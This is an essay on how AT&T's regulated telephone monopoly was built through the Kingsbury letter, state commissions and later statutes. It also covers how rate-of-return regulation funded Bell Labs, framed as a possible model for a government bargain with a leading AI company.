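# The AT&amp;T regulated-monopoly bargain and Bell Labs as a model for AI

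## What did AT&amp;T and the US government trade, and how did a regulated monopoly result?

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the telephone service in the United States and nearly all of its long-distance lines. It accepted regulated prices and public duties, and in return governments protected it from most competitors. A government could offer a leading artificial intelligence (AI) company a similar bargain, protecting it from competition in exchange for duties about safety and access.

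AT&T headed a group of companies known as the Bell System, after Alexander Graham Bell, who patented the telephone in 1876. AT&T itself ran the long-distance lines. Local companies under its control, such as New York Telephone, ran the exchanges, where switchboard operators connected customers' lines. Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Labs did the research. The settlement of an antitrust suit broke up the group in 1984.

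Much of the argument about AT&T concerns natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divided the output. Jessica Melugin (2021), in *Antitrust's Greatest Misses*, quotes a similar definition from the OECD but denies that telephony fitted it. Suppose that wiring a town costs $1 million however many people sign up, and that each customer then costs $20 to serve. One company can serve 50,000 customers for $2 million, while two companies that each wire the whole town need $3 million. A company can also hold a monopoly in a market that doesn't meet this cost condition, because it owns the patents, has bought its rivals, or is protected by a law that forbids anyone else to enter.

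A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms, as railways had to. A consent decree is a settlement of a government lawsuit that a court enters as a binding order. AT&T's first big settlement with the US government, in 1913, was based on a letter, but in 1956 the company agreed to a consent decree that opened its patents and kept it out of other industries. A frontier AI developer, the possible modern counterpart of AT&T, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

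### Two telephones on one desk

Until 1894 Bell's monopoly rested on its patents. Then the main patents expired, and thousands of independents (companies outside the Bell System) went into business. They began in places Bell had not wired and soon moved into the cities it served. Adam Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, reports that the number of telephones per thousand Americans rose from 4.8 in 1895 to 82 in 1910. By 1907 the independents had 51 percent of the local business. AT&T's return on investment fell from an average of 46 percent in the patent years to 8 percent in 1906.

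Thierer, who wrote at the free-market Heritage Foundation, credits competition with the boom, though better and cheaper equipment surely deserves some of the credit. AT&T said its charges had fallen just as steeply in cities where it had no rival, because its costs were falling everywhere. Still, most of the new lines in small towns came from companies that would not have existed while the patents were in force, and AT&T had previously shown little interest in those towns.

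The competing networks did not connect, so a customer of one company could not call a customer of the other. People called this "dual service". *Universal Service*, Milton Mueller's (1997) history of the period, describes the Hotel Oregon in Portland, which had telephones from the independent Home company in its 400 rooms and 45 Bell telephones in its public areas. A guest who wanted to call a Bell subscriber had to walk to the lobby or a hallway, and when a call came in over Bell's lines, the staff had to find the guest. The two switchboards stood in the same room. Home was willing to connect them, but Bell refused and offered instead to put a second telephone in every bedroom.

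Like Bell, many independents opposed connection, because a telephone company's best selling point was subscribers whom its rivals' customers couldn't call. Mueller argues that both sides' refusal to connect made the national network spread faster, because each raced to sign up towns before the other.

Theodore Vail, who had been AT&T's president in the 1880s, returned to the post on April 30, 1907, and set out to end the race. The company was under growing financial pressure and had lost half the market. Its new slogan was "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Vail used "universal service" to mean a network on which every subscriber could reach every other. The phrase's current meaning, an affordable telephone in every home, came decades later, as Mueller shows.

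Vail used several methods to build a single telephone system. AT&T bought independents and refused to connect its long-distance lines to those that still competed with it. It signed up smaller, non-competing independents as affiliates that could use those lines, which deprived its rivals of allies. Western Electric, which had sold only within the Bell System, began to sell telephones to independents. In 1909 AT&T also bought about 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and Vail became president of both companies, according to *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, in the trade outlet Broadband Breakfast.

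The remaining part of the strategy was political, and Vail now asked for the public regulation that AT&T had long resisted. In the annual report for 1910, he told shareholders that rival exchanges duplicated wires, conduits and switchboards to compete for the same customers, while a single regulated company could put that money into one network and earn a steady return. He argued that competition and regulation were "inconsistent with each other", so the public had to choose between them. The libertarian site Mises Wire quotes another passage from the same report, in which Vail offers to work under "such control and regulation as will afford the public much better service" than either competition or a state-owned monopoly could.

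Thierer quotes the business historian Richard Vietor, who calls regulation Vail's "quid pro quo for avoiding competition" and the only politically acceptable route to a monopoly. Thierer also quotes the historian Gerald Brock, who sees regulation as a way for AT&T to reduce risk by giving up the chance of very high profits in return for a limited but dependable return and less danger of an antitrust suit or a state takeover.

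### The letter of December 1913

By the end of 1913 both dangers were close. Mueller lists disputes over rates or antitrust in almost every state, a federal antitrust case over AT&T's conduct in the Pacific Northwest, and a suit by a shareholder of an AT&T affiliate, who accused AT&T of driving the affiliate towards bankruptcy to buy it cheaply. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, wanted the government to own the wires, as it owned the post, and was working with two congressmen on a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines. Meanwhile, AT&T had tried to buy a large group of Ohio independents that J. P. Morgan's bank controlled. After long talks with federal and state officials, AT&T learned that the government would treat the purchase as a breach of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law.

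On December 19, 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury made three promises in a letter to Attorney General James McReynolds, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying independent telephone companies that competed with it, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines under certain conditions.

The conditions deserve a close look, because they took back most of what the third promise seemed to give:

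- The offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart. About 95 percent of all calls at the time went less far than that.
- The independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange.
- Its customers paid the normal long-distance charge plus ten cents a call. State commissions that had ordered connections usually set the extra fee at a third to a half of that.
- Bell's operators had to control the whole long-distance circuit, and it had to run over Bell's wires wherever Bell had any, so independent long-distance companies could carry none of the traffic.
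- An independent's customer could call a Bell customer, but a Bell customer could not call back.

Independents still welcomed the letter and spoke of a "gift from Santa Claus Bell". They called its connection terms "absurd" and "insane" but expected to negotiate better ones, which they did not get. When the head of Buffalo's independent company wrote to Kingsbury in October 1914 to ask for calls in both directions, Kingsbury conceded nothing, and an appeal to the Justice Department did not help. Mueller finds no evidence that any sizable independent ever connected under the letter's terms. The number of independent telephones linked to Bell's network grew by 8 percent in the year before the letter took effect and by only 3 percent between 1915 and 1916.

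President Wilson saw a victory, writing in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913) that it was "very gratifying" that the company should "volunteer to adjust the business to the conditions of competition". The financier George Perkins did not think the country needed a competitive telephone system, which he compared to a competitive post office. In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), he saw only two sensible courses: government ownership or one great system under federal supervision. He thought the connection terms would leave the independents regulated by the Bell System.

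Perkins also complained that the administration had settled a major question of economic policy in private, with one company, based on the Attorney General's view of the law. Another Attorney General might take a different view, and within a year one did.

### Where the monopoly came from

The letter set no telephone prices and created no exclusive territory. It left rival exchanges in place in 1,234 towns and cities where they competed directly with Bell, and in another 630 where they competed with an independent affiliated with Bell. This counts against claims such as one in a centenary event announcement that Community Networks (2013) passed on, which said the settlement "gave AT&T a legal monopoly in most of the U.S." Mueller calls the letter "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly", which seems right. AT&T and various public bodies built the monopoly over more than twenty years,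 both before and after the letter.

Officials first loosened the ban on purchases. In the annual report for 1914 the Attorney General interpreted the letter as allowing competing local exchanges to merge, even when one was Bell's, and in 1917 the government agreed that Bell could buy a competitor if it sold as many telephones to independents elsewhere, as History of Computer Communications recounts in *Monopoly Asserted*. The 1917 rule held AT&T's total number of telephones level, but the easiest way to comply was to swap towns. In western New York, Bell took Buffalo and the independents took Rochester and Jamestown, which left one telephone company in each place where there had been two.

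The states did more than Washington to keep new companies out. State regulatory commissions, many of them set up around 1910, approved local telephone prices, generally at a level that covered a company's costs plus a return on its capital. Thierer reports that 40 of the 48 states were regulating telephone rates by 1922. Many commissions also decided who could enter the business. In Ohio, a new company needed a certificate that the public interest required its service. In 1912 the Ohio commission refused one to a company that wanted to serve the village of New Washington at lower prices than the existing supplier, even though the village government supported the application. When another small company applied because the incumbent had let its equipment decay, the commission told it that the remedy for bad service was a complaint to the commission.

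Federal regulation began in 1910, when Congress put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railways. On August 1, 1918, with the country at war, Burleson took control of the telephone and telegraph systems for the federal government and kept Vail in charge of the telephones.

Vail worried about this at first, but the terms favored AT&T. Thierer takes them from N. R. Danielian's critical 1939 history of the company. The government agreed to pay AT&T 4.5 percent of the telephone companies' gross operating revenues, set aside money for depreciation at 5.72 percent of the plant, cover all interest and dividends, and return the property in its original condition. AT&T could inspect the Postmaster General's books at any time. Long-distance rates rose by 20 percent in under six months. Burleson approved roughly $50 million in rate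 increases, of which about $42 million went to AT&T. When the government returned the system on August 1, 1919, it added $13 million to cover losses, though Thierer could not find any. Burleson also set standard long-distance rates across the country based on average cost, so callers in large cities paid more than their calls cost and rural callers paid less.

After the war, about a thousand places still had competing exchanges, including twelve major cities. The Clayton Act of 1914, which forbade mergers that created a monopoly, was an obstacle to combining them. Bell and the independents jointly asked Congress for an exemption, and the Willis-Graham Act of 1921 allowed telephone companies to merge if the ICC approved. The bill's Senate sponsor said that most people who had thought about the matter preferred "one telephone system in a community that serves all the people", even at a higher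 price. A House committee saw "nothing to be gained by local competition in the telephone business". Between 1921 and 1934 the ICC approved 271 of the 274 purchases AT&T proposed. According to Broadband Breakfast, Bell had 64 percent of the country's telephones in 1921, and 83 percent in 1939, along with 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

Congress completed the regulatory structure with the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to give Americans, as far as possible, a rapid and efficient nationwide service "with adequate facilities at reasonable charges". The FCC could require interstate rates to be "just and reasonable". It could also block rivals, because a company needed an FCC certificate of "public convenience and necessity" to build a competing line.

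| Step | What AT&T gained | What AT&T owed |
|---|---|---|
| State commissions, mostly from around 1910 | Protection from new local rivals in many states | Local prices and service under public control |
| ICC oversight, 1910 | The standing of a regulated utility | Interstate service under federal supervision |
| Kingsbury letter, 1913 | Relief from the threat of an antitrust suit and a takeover | Sale of Western Union, no purchases of competing independents, limited long-distance connection |
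| Federal control, 1918–19 | Higher rates, a fee on revenues, cover for interest and dividends | A year of operation under the Postmaster General |
| Willis-Graham Act, 1921 | A way to buy competitors despite antitrust law | ICC approval for each merger |
| Communications Act, 1934 | A federal barrier to new competing lines | "Just and reasonable" interstate rates under the FCC |

AT&T's gains and duties came from different authorities in different years, so no single document contains the bargain. Only the 1913 letter looks much like an exchange of promises. Anyone who tried to repeat the arrangement on purpose, with one statute or contract, would be doing something the United States never did with the telephone.

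### Did policy make the monopoly?

Historians have long argued about whether one telephone network was cheaper than two. If it was, these officials were sensible to accept a monopoly and regulate it; otherwise, they created the monopoly that they then spent decades regulating. The answer matters to anyone who would protect a company today on the ground that its market has room for only one.

Thierer firmly attributes the monopoly to policy. He argues that the cost of entry cannot have been prohibitive, because thousands of companies had entered the business in a few years. Bigger telephone companies did not have lower costs either. The economist J. Maurice Clark wrote in 1923 that they showed "no signs of economy with increased size, but rather the opposite", which counts against calling the industry a natural monopoly. An exchange with ten thousand subscribers has far more possible connections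 to handle than one with a thousand, and the early switchboards did not scale well.

Thierer argues that several rules combined to end competition. Commissions refused licences to newcomers to prevent "duplication". They also averaged prices so that city customers subsidised rural ones, which meant newcomers could not undercut rural prices that were already below cost. A company that provides such a subsidy needs a large, secure business elsewhere to pay for it, which gives the commission a reason to protect that business. Thierer quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under steady pressure to look after the companies it regulates.

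Thierer's argument about prices explains less than he suggests. Rate averaging makes rural service less attractive to a newcomer, but it makes city service more attractive, because the incumbent overcharges city customers. Only a legal bar on entry keeps rivals out of the cities. The timing is also a problem, because Los Angeles and Buffalo had each settled on a single telephone company before Burleson took over any wires. Thierer calls the year of federal control "the nail in the coffin of competition" and gives even more weight to the national rate averaging that began then.

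Mueller, whose book centres on those mergers, agrees with Thierer that lower costs did not drive them. Merged companies often could not use the equipment they had bought, they lost income from people who had been paying for two telephones, and they generally wanted to raise prices. In Buffalo the Postal Telegraph company, a heavy user, calculated that its telephone bill would triple. But people wanted to be able to call everyone, which a divided network did not allow, so Mueller does not think that officials imposed the monopoly on an unwilling public.

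A hundred people on one network can form 4,950 pairs. If they are split into two separate networks of fifty, only 2,450 pairs can talk. Each person therefore has a reason to join the larger network, and each one who joins gives the next person a stronger reason to do the same. Mueller calls this effect a demand-side economy because the advantage of size comes from what customers get, not from lower production costs.

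In Buffalo, Bell had almost three times as many subscribers as the independent company. The independent advertised its lower rates and local ownership and installed fast, efficient automatic switching, but it kept losing customers. In Jamestown, a smaller city nearby, the same independent had more subscribers than Bell, and Bell lost ground. We would not expect this pattern if Bell's costs or service had been decisive.

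Kentucky's voters also supported consolidation. In November 1917, 63 percent approved an amendment exempting telephone companies from the state constitution's ban on mergers between competing carriers. Businesses pushed hardest for one system because they were the ones paying for two telephones. In a small 1916 survey in Los Angeles, all fifty businessmen said that being unable to reach people on the other service sometimes troubled them, while a third of the fifty housewives said it did not.

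A single telephone network did not require a single company. If the rivals had connected their systems, callers could have reached everyone and still chosen between suppliers. In June 1915, Los Angeles voters backed compulsory connection by 63,194 votes to 14,921. But the city's engineer had already reported that a central switching office to link the two systems would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of both companies' combined revenue. A merger would be cheaper. After that report, the idea of connection faded, and the city refused to renew Bell's franchise until the companies merged, which they did under Bell's ownership.

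Elsewhere the result depended on how the authorities wrote the order. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, the state commission connected only the long-distance lines. Bell's local exchange was much smaller than its rival's, and people had subscribed to it mainly for its long-distance lines. It gradually lost its customers over the next four years and closed. In Janesville the commission connected local calls as well. The two companies' market shares steadied there, though the companies eventually merged. Two towns are limited evidence, but they suggest that full connection gave competition a better chance than partial connection did. Mueller finds that in Kentucky, Bell held back the benefits of a unified service as leverage until it could get a merger and a rate increase together.

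Long-distance service, by contrast, may have been a natural monopoly. An essay in American Heritage calls it the greatest one on earth until microwave radio let a rival carry calls between cities without duplicating AT&T's lines. This is at least plausible, since the business consisted largely of copper wire strung across a continent. If so, the bargain covered one market that had room for only one supplier for a few decades, and thousands of local markets where the case for monopoly rested on other grounds.

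The evidence better supports Mueller's argument for the cities and Thierer's for the small towns. City customers were moving towards a single network before most of the legal barriers existed, although officials let this happen through mergers that they could have used antitrust laws to stop. In places like New Washington, by Mueller's own account, only the commission blocked a willing competitor with lower prices and local support. Both accounts point to law as the reason the monopoly lasted so long. Customers' wish for one network explains why a city had only one telephone company in 1917, but not why a newcomer with a different technology needed a federal certificate forty years later.

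Ajit Pai (2013) argued against a new Kingsbury Commitment in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, given on the original's hundredth anniversary, as telephone traffic was moving onto the internet. He called the original "a wolf in sheep's clothing". He argued that Western Union had never been a serious rival in long-distance telephony, so AT&T lost little in that market by selling it. In his view, the ban on purchases led to swaps that preserved the independents as companies but ended their competition with Bell, and the connection offer removed the independents' reason to build their own long-distance network.

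Pai drew three lessons from this. First, governments should not try to manage competition, because they cannot foresee where it will come from; his example was the millions of Americans who had dropped their landlines for mobile and internet calling. Second, they should not confuse the survival of competitors with competition. Third, they should "beware of businesses bearing commitments", since a company that knows its industry far better than its regulator does will offer the promises that suit it. A similar warning, "Beware of monopolies extolling monopoly", is the first lesson for regulating digital platforms in a ProMarket essay for the telephone's 150th anniversary in March 2026.

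Pai relies on Thierer's history and overstates the letter's importance. Mueller shows that the ban on purchases held up mergers that AT&T, the independents and local officials all wanted, so the letter hardly "paved the way" for the monopoly. The third lesson does not depend on the letter's importance, and the details of the connection offer support that lesson: the fifty-mile limit, the ten-cent fee and the one-way calls all favoured AT&T, which had proposed them. Pai adds that promises of this kind are seldom voluntary, because companies usually make them under threat of regulation. AT&T was under that threat in December 1913, when it faced an antitrust case and a Postmaster General who wanted to take over its wires, yet it gave up very little in the settlement.

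## How did regulated telephone prices work, and did they make Bell Labs possible?

State commissions and the FCC controlled telephone prices through rate-of-return regulation, which lets a firm recover its costs plus a set percentage on its invested capital. Three quarters of American electricity and gas customers still buy from companies regulated this way, so much of the evidence on how it works comes from power companies.

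### Cost plus a return

A commission first works out how much money the company may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include wages, repairs and office rent. Depreciation spreads the purchase price of a switch or a cable over the years it lasts. The rate base is the capital invested in the business, less the depreciation already charged. The allowed return is the percentage that the commission thinks lenders and shareholders need. The commission then divides the total by the amount of service sold to get a price. The method is "one big division problem", in the words of American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?*

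Suppose a hypothetical telephone company with 50 million lines spends $2 billion a year on operations and records $0.5 billion in depreciation. It has $10 billion of plant, on which the commission allows an 8 percent return. That return is $0.8 billion, so the company may collect $3.3 billion a year, or $66 per line.

If the company spends another $100 million a year on scientists and the commission accepts this as an operating cost, allowed revenue rises to $3.4 billion and each customer's yearly bill rises by $2 to $68. The company still has its $800 million for lenders and shareholders. A company with competitors couldn't count on recovering the expense this way, because a rival that did no research could charge $2 less.

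The shareholders don't gain much from success either. If the scientists find a way to cut operating costs by $300 million, the commission can pass the whole saving on to customers the next time it sets prices. The formula makes it safe for the company to pay for research but gives it no strong financial reason to do so.

In practice, prices lag behind costs. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) describes the usual procedure for setting them, called a rate case. The company submits its planned spending. The commission then picks a twelve-month "test year" to measure costs, strikes out what it considers imprudent, and sets prices that may last for several years. Until the next case, the company keeps whatever it saves and absorbs whatever it overspends. A manager who cut the research budget right after a rate case would therefore raise profits until the next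 one. Research costs shareholders nothing only once prices have caught up with spending.

The return is the hardest number to set. A commission can look up the interest on a company's debts, but it has to estimate what shareholders would demand, and the company has an incentive to argue for a high figure. Using four decades of American electricity and gas cases, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis compared the returns on equity that commissions approved with a standard financial estimate of what shareholders required. Over the last three decades, the approved returns were one to five percentage points higher than the estimate. Companies asked for new cases quickly when capital became more expensive and kept the old prices in place when it became cheaper. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

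### The incentive to build too much

A return above the true cost of capital overpays shareholders and, in theory, can also change what the company builds. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) applied this theory to the telephone and telegraph industry.

Suppose investors would supply capital at 7 percent and the commission lets the company earn 8 percent on it. The company could spend $100 million on automatic switches that would save $6 million a year in operators' wages. Ignoring depreciation, the capital costs $7 million a year, so the switches would waste $1 million a year, and a company in a competitive market would not buy them. The regulated company gains by buying them because it may collect $8 million a year from customers on the new plant and owes investors only $7 million. The wage saving passes to customers at the next rate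 case, so they pay a net $2 million a year more, of which $1 million is profit and $1 million is waste.

The general argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let *R* be revenue, *L* the amount of labour, *w* the wage, *K* the amount of capital, *r* the true cost of capital and *s* the allowed return, with *s* greater than *r*. Then

Profit = *R* − *wL* − *rK*

and the commission imposes the ceiling

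*R* − *wL* ≤ *sK*

When the company earns everything the ceiling permits, *R* − *wL* equals *sK*. Substituting that into the first line gives

Profit = (*s* − *r*) × *K*

Profit is now a fixed margin on each dollar of capital, and the only way to earn more is to have more capital. To find the mix of inputs the company will choose, we maximise profit subject to the ceiling. Write λ for the extra profit that one more dollar of permitted earnings would bring, a number between 0 and 1. The company hires labour until the last unit brings in revenue of *w*, as any firm would. It adds capital until the last unit brings in only

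*r* − λ(*s* − *r*)/(1 − λ)

which is less than *r*. The company therefore behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is, and it uses more capital and less labour than the cheapest way of producing the same service would require. This is the Averch–Johnson effect. It disappears if the commission sets *s* exactly equal to *r*, since an extra dollar of plant then earns no margin.

Averch and Johnson also concluded that a regulated company may gain by entering a second regulated market even if it loses money there, which worried AT&T's would-be competitors. Suppose the company puts $1 billion into a new service that earns 5 percent. The plant joins the rate base, so if the company is allowed to earn 8 percent on it, it can collect the missing $30 million from its ordinary telephone customers, as long as they will pay. It can then drive out or deter a rival that would have supplied the new service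 at lower cost.

Early tests on utilities mostly found the Averch-Johnson effect. *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville, 1974) compared electric power plants and reported strong confirmation. *A Study of the Averch-Johnson Hypothesis in the Telecommunications Industry* (Mirucki) tested a telephone company, Bell Canada, from 1952 to 1976. It also found the effect, though the results depended on how the study divided the period.

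Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) found that costs, and capital's share of them, rose as the allowed return fell towards the cost of capital. This fits the model, in which the company keeps expanding until its average earnings per dollar of plant fall to the allowed return, so a lower allowed return means more plant. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that a one-point increase in the allowed return on equity was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital, which fits the strict model less well. Both results suggest that regulation distorts investment, but they conflict on whether a lower allowed return makes the distortion better or worse.

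In 1974 the economist Paul Joskow disputed the assumption in Averch and Johnson's model that a commission constantly watches a company's returns and pulls them back to the permitted level. He argued that commissions mainly want to avoid complaints, and that customers complain about rising prices, not about profits. A company whose costs are falling can leave its prices alone and keep nearly all it earns, because nobody asks for a hearing. The formula takes effect only when costs rise and the company needs higher prices.

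*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (Israilevich and Kowalewski, 1987) checked this against data from seven Ohio electricity companies between 1965 and 1982. The companies rarely asked for hearings while costs fell in the 1960s, but asked repeatedly when costs soared after 1975. They also produced less efficiently in the later years, as Joskow would expect. The larger harm, which neither theory put at its centre, was that regulation markedly slowed the companies' adoption of better technology. Contrary to Joskow, this effect was weaker in the years of frequent hearings.

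If Joskow is right, the Bell System had a better reason to invent than the formula alone suggests. In a business with falling costs, a company could keep the savings from a cheaper cable or switch until somebody demanded a review, which might not happen for years.

The Averch–Johnson effect is probably real but seems fairly small. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis put the total excess cost to American electricity and gas customers at about $7 billion a year. They attribute most of it to the high returns themselves and treat the extra plant as "second order". They add that other problems, such as permitting barriers, push utilities to build too little. Some governments may also want more plant than a market would supply. According to Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, the bias towards capital supported universal electrification in the twentieth century.

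But it doesn't explain why AT&T paid for physics, because a scientist's salary is an operating cost, which earns no return. To explain that, we have to look at where the money for research came from.

### How the money reached the laboratory

AT&T and Western Electric created Bell Telephone Laboratories on January 1, 1925, mostly from Western Electric's engineering department, and owned it jointly. Telephone customers paid for most of its work in two ways.

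The first ran through licence contracts between AT&T and its local companies. Mercure, a judge in a later court case, described the contracts as giving a local company the use of AT&T's patents, Western Electric's technology, and the Labs' research and systems engineering in return for a fee. In 1918 the government agreed to pay AT&T this fee at 4.5 percent of revenue. AT&T later cut it to 1.5 percent by 1929 and about 1 percent by the 1950s. State regulators let the companies pass the fee on to customers. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) describes it as a tax on telephone service that raised more than enough for almost six decades of "unfettered investigations". Bolter and McConnaughey, in an essay on telephone innovation before and after the breakup, put the local companies' payments for research and systems engineering at $464.5 million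 in 1982.

The rest of the customers' money came through Western Electric, which paid the Labs to design the equipment it manufactured and recovered the expense through its prices. According to Bolter and McConnaughey, this design work took 60 percent of the Labs' research budget in 1979, and research and systems engineering took the other 40 percent.

The two routes affected bills differently. Customers of the invented company above paid off its $100 million of research within the year, because it was an operating cost. Suppose Western Electric had instead spent the $100 million on developing a new switch and added it to the price of equipment that lasts twenty years. The $100 million would then enter the rate base, and customers would pay $13 million in the first year ($5 million of depreciation and an $8 million return), or 26 cents a line, and $184 million over the twenty years. If the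 allowed return was above the cost of capital, shareholders also earned a margin on such development that they did not earn on research.

This made Western Electric's prices important, but commissions struggled to check them. A state commission regulated the telephone company in its own state but had no control over Western Electric. The usual test of a fair price is what other buyers pay, but Western Electric sold mostly to the Bell companies, which bought most of their equipment from it. Development costs were also hard to divide. The No. 4 ESS, a long-distance switching machine that entered service in 1976, cost Western Electric more than $400 million, including $150 million for development. Nobody outside the company could easily tell how much of that $150 million belonged in the price of one machine in one state.

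AT&T owned both the local telephone company and its equipment supplier, Western Electric, so an overcharge stayed within the group. If Western Electric charged $110 for equipment worth $100, it kept the extra $10 as profit, and the local company could put the full $110 in its rate base and earn a return on it. Customers would then be paying a return on $10 that AT&T had only moved from one subsidiary to another. Even if AT&T rarely did this, the possibility explains why the federal government repeatedly tried to make it sell Western Electric, as Noll (2015) recalls in *Memories*.

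Military contracts, funded by taxpayers, were a third source of money. A. Michael Noll, an engineer at the Labs in the 1960s, lists military work on early radar, undersea sonar, the Nike missile systems and the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations built to detect a Soviet attack.

Little of this money paid for the research that made the Labs famous. Noll reports that about 6 percent of the staff worked in the formal Research Area and that research of all kinds took about 12 percent of the budget. In the mid-1960s the Bell System spent 2.8 percent of its revenue on research and development, including 0.3 percent on research. The research share of the hypothetical $66 bill would be 20 cents a year. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* says "a few pennies of every dollar" spent on long-distance calls went to the Labs and Western Electric, which is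 about right for research and development combined. But most of those pennies paid for engineering that any large equipment maker would have needed to do.

### What the Labs produced

The most important invention was the transistor, which a Bell Labs team built in December 1947. A telephone signal fades as it travels, so a long line needs amplifiers, and an exchange needs thousands of switches. The Bell System used vacuum tubes as amplifiers. A transistor could amplify or switch a current in a tiny piece of solid material, using much less power than a tube. Transistors were first used in hearing aids, and later in military equipment, the telephone network, radios and computers.

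In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Labs, published a theory of communication that treated information as a measurable quantity. He showed that every channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry messages reliably, whatever the messages are about. Digital networks depend on this theory. The Labs also produced the solar cell, some of the first lasers, early communications satellites, the basic idea of the cellular telephone network, the Unix operating system and the C programming language.

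Noll puts the staff of Bell Labs at over 14,000 in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. About 3,300 of the 1982 staff had doctorates and another 6,000 had master's degrees, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, an article from the time of the breakup. *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (Gertner 2026) puts the budget in the early 1980s at $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. Bell Labs scientists have now shared in 11 Nobel Prizes, and the organisation has some 30,000 patents. Time magazine called it "a gigantic down-to-earth workshop", which fairly describes where most of the staff worked.

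Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of the Labs, says its managers counted an invention as an innovation only once the company had manufactured it and put it to use on a large scale. Researchers learned to think the same way. In the early 1950s Morris Tanenbaum was looking for a better transistor material than germanium, a rare metal that worked badly when hot. On the evening of March 17, 1955, he made a working transistor by melting aluminium wires into thin layers of silicon. He wrote in his notebook that this looked like the transistor they had been waiting for and that it "should be a cinch to make."

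### Was it the monopoly?

This record is usually attributed to money that no competitor could take away. Gertner thinks the Labs' greatest good fortune was that a monopoly could wait for results. Bell Labs engineers first sketched a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, though regulators caused some of the delay. Individual scientists benefited too. A former administrator of an engineering school told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that Bell Labs was the real "ivory tower", because university scientists spent their time chasing grants, according to a 1991 article from the American Institute of Physics. Physics Today adds that General Electric and IBM, which also did basic research, had monopolies or near-monopolies of their own.

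The dates don't fit this explanation very well. By 1930 Bell Labs already had the Bell System's money and was strong in the fields it needed. Yet it did not stand out from other leading industrial laboratories, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. RCA was developing television, and a chemist at Du Pont was creating nylon. The telephone monopoly was about as secure in 1930 as in 1947, so something else must account for much of what later set Bell Labs apart.

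The job market has changed since the Depression, when most universities and companies had no money to hire. In those years Mervin Kelly, a young manager who later became the Labs' president, travelled the country making offers to the best scientists he could find. At MIT he talked to the physicist William Shockley, telephoned New York for permission, and made him an offer that he had to answer on the spot. Shockley accepted. Kelly also hired Gerald Pearson and John Pierce, and his recruits from those years went on to work on the transistor, the solar cell and the first communications satellite. A large budget alone wouldn't let a laboratory repeat this today, because many other employers with large budgets would be bidding for the same people.

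The Second World War and the Cold War also helped. Military work on radar and missile defence gave the Labs ideas and materials for civilian products. It also convinced Kelly that future electronics would be too complicated for physicists alone. He put chemists, metallurgists and circuit engineers on the same teams, including the one that built the transistor, and he designed the new campus at Murray Hill, New Jersey, so that people had to walk past other departments.

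The telephone network also gave the Labs a constant supply of hard problems. Arno Penzias, one of the Labs' Nobel laureates, told Gertner that it was "a problem-rich environment". Researchers had to work out how to send a call under the Atlantic, then how to send a million a day, then how to bill for them, and they had to design a cable sheath that shipworms could not chew through. They knew that if they solved such a problem, Western Electric could manufacture the solution and the Bell System would install it. Gertner suspects that this connection between laboratory, factory and network was the main reason for the Labs' success. Labs managers made a similar argument in 1976 while fighting a breakup, pointing out that the British Post Office had needed a group of five companies to help it build a switching system much smaller than the No. 4 ESS.

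A monopoly was evidently not enough to produce Bell Labs. Most foreign telephone systems were government monopolies and, like AT&T, had captive customers and no rivals. Yet Gertner notes that other telecommunications companies did not do the kind of research Bell Labs did, and that nothing forced the Labs to do it either. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that one could only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". Besides its monopoly, the Bell System had its own manufacturer, a very large home market and managers who chose to spend the money this way.

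Still, these rival explanations depend on the monopoly more than they appear to. Kelly could hire in the 1930s because customers kept paying their telephone bills. One company owned the laboratory, the factory and most of the network because regulators and courts had allowed it to. The war is the explanation that depends least on the monopoly, since the government paid for the war work directly and had other contractors it could use.

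The monopoly also limited what customers could buy, more than it limited what the Labs invented. In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, a Labs engineer, developed a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T kept it off the market because executives feared that people would stop using the telephone for business deals and private matters if they thought they might be recorded. A company with competitors might have had the same fear, but it would have had to consider that someone else might sell the machine.

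Other delays had more ordinary causes. Bolter and McConnaughey point out that independent companies offered telephones in colours other than black in 1926, and the Bell System did so in 1955. AT&T introduced push-button dialling mainly because it made the network run better, and gave little thought to the new services that buttons would allow. In the 1960s and 1970s, banks and manufacturers built private networks because the telephone companies were so slow to offer services that the technology already allowed. The National Research Council found that the Bell System adopted some of the Labs' inventions very slowly or not at all. Noll, who admired the system, called it "a benevolent monopoly", and he had a case on quality and price, but the system's engineers decided what customers needed.

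Rate-of-return regulation probably made this worse. If a better switch becomes available when an exchange's current one has ten years of depreciation left, a company that replaces the old switch early must persuade the commission to let customers keep paying for equipment no longer in use. A company with no competitors can avoid having to do this by delaying the replacement.

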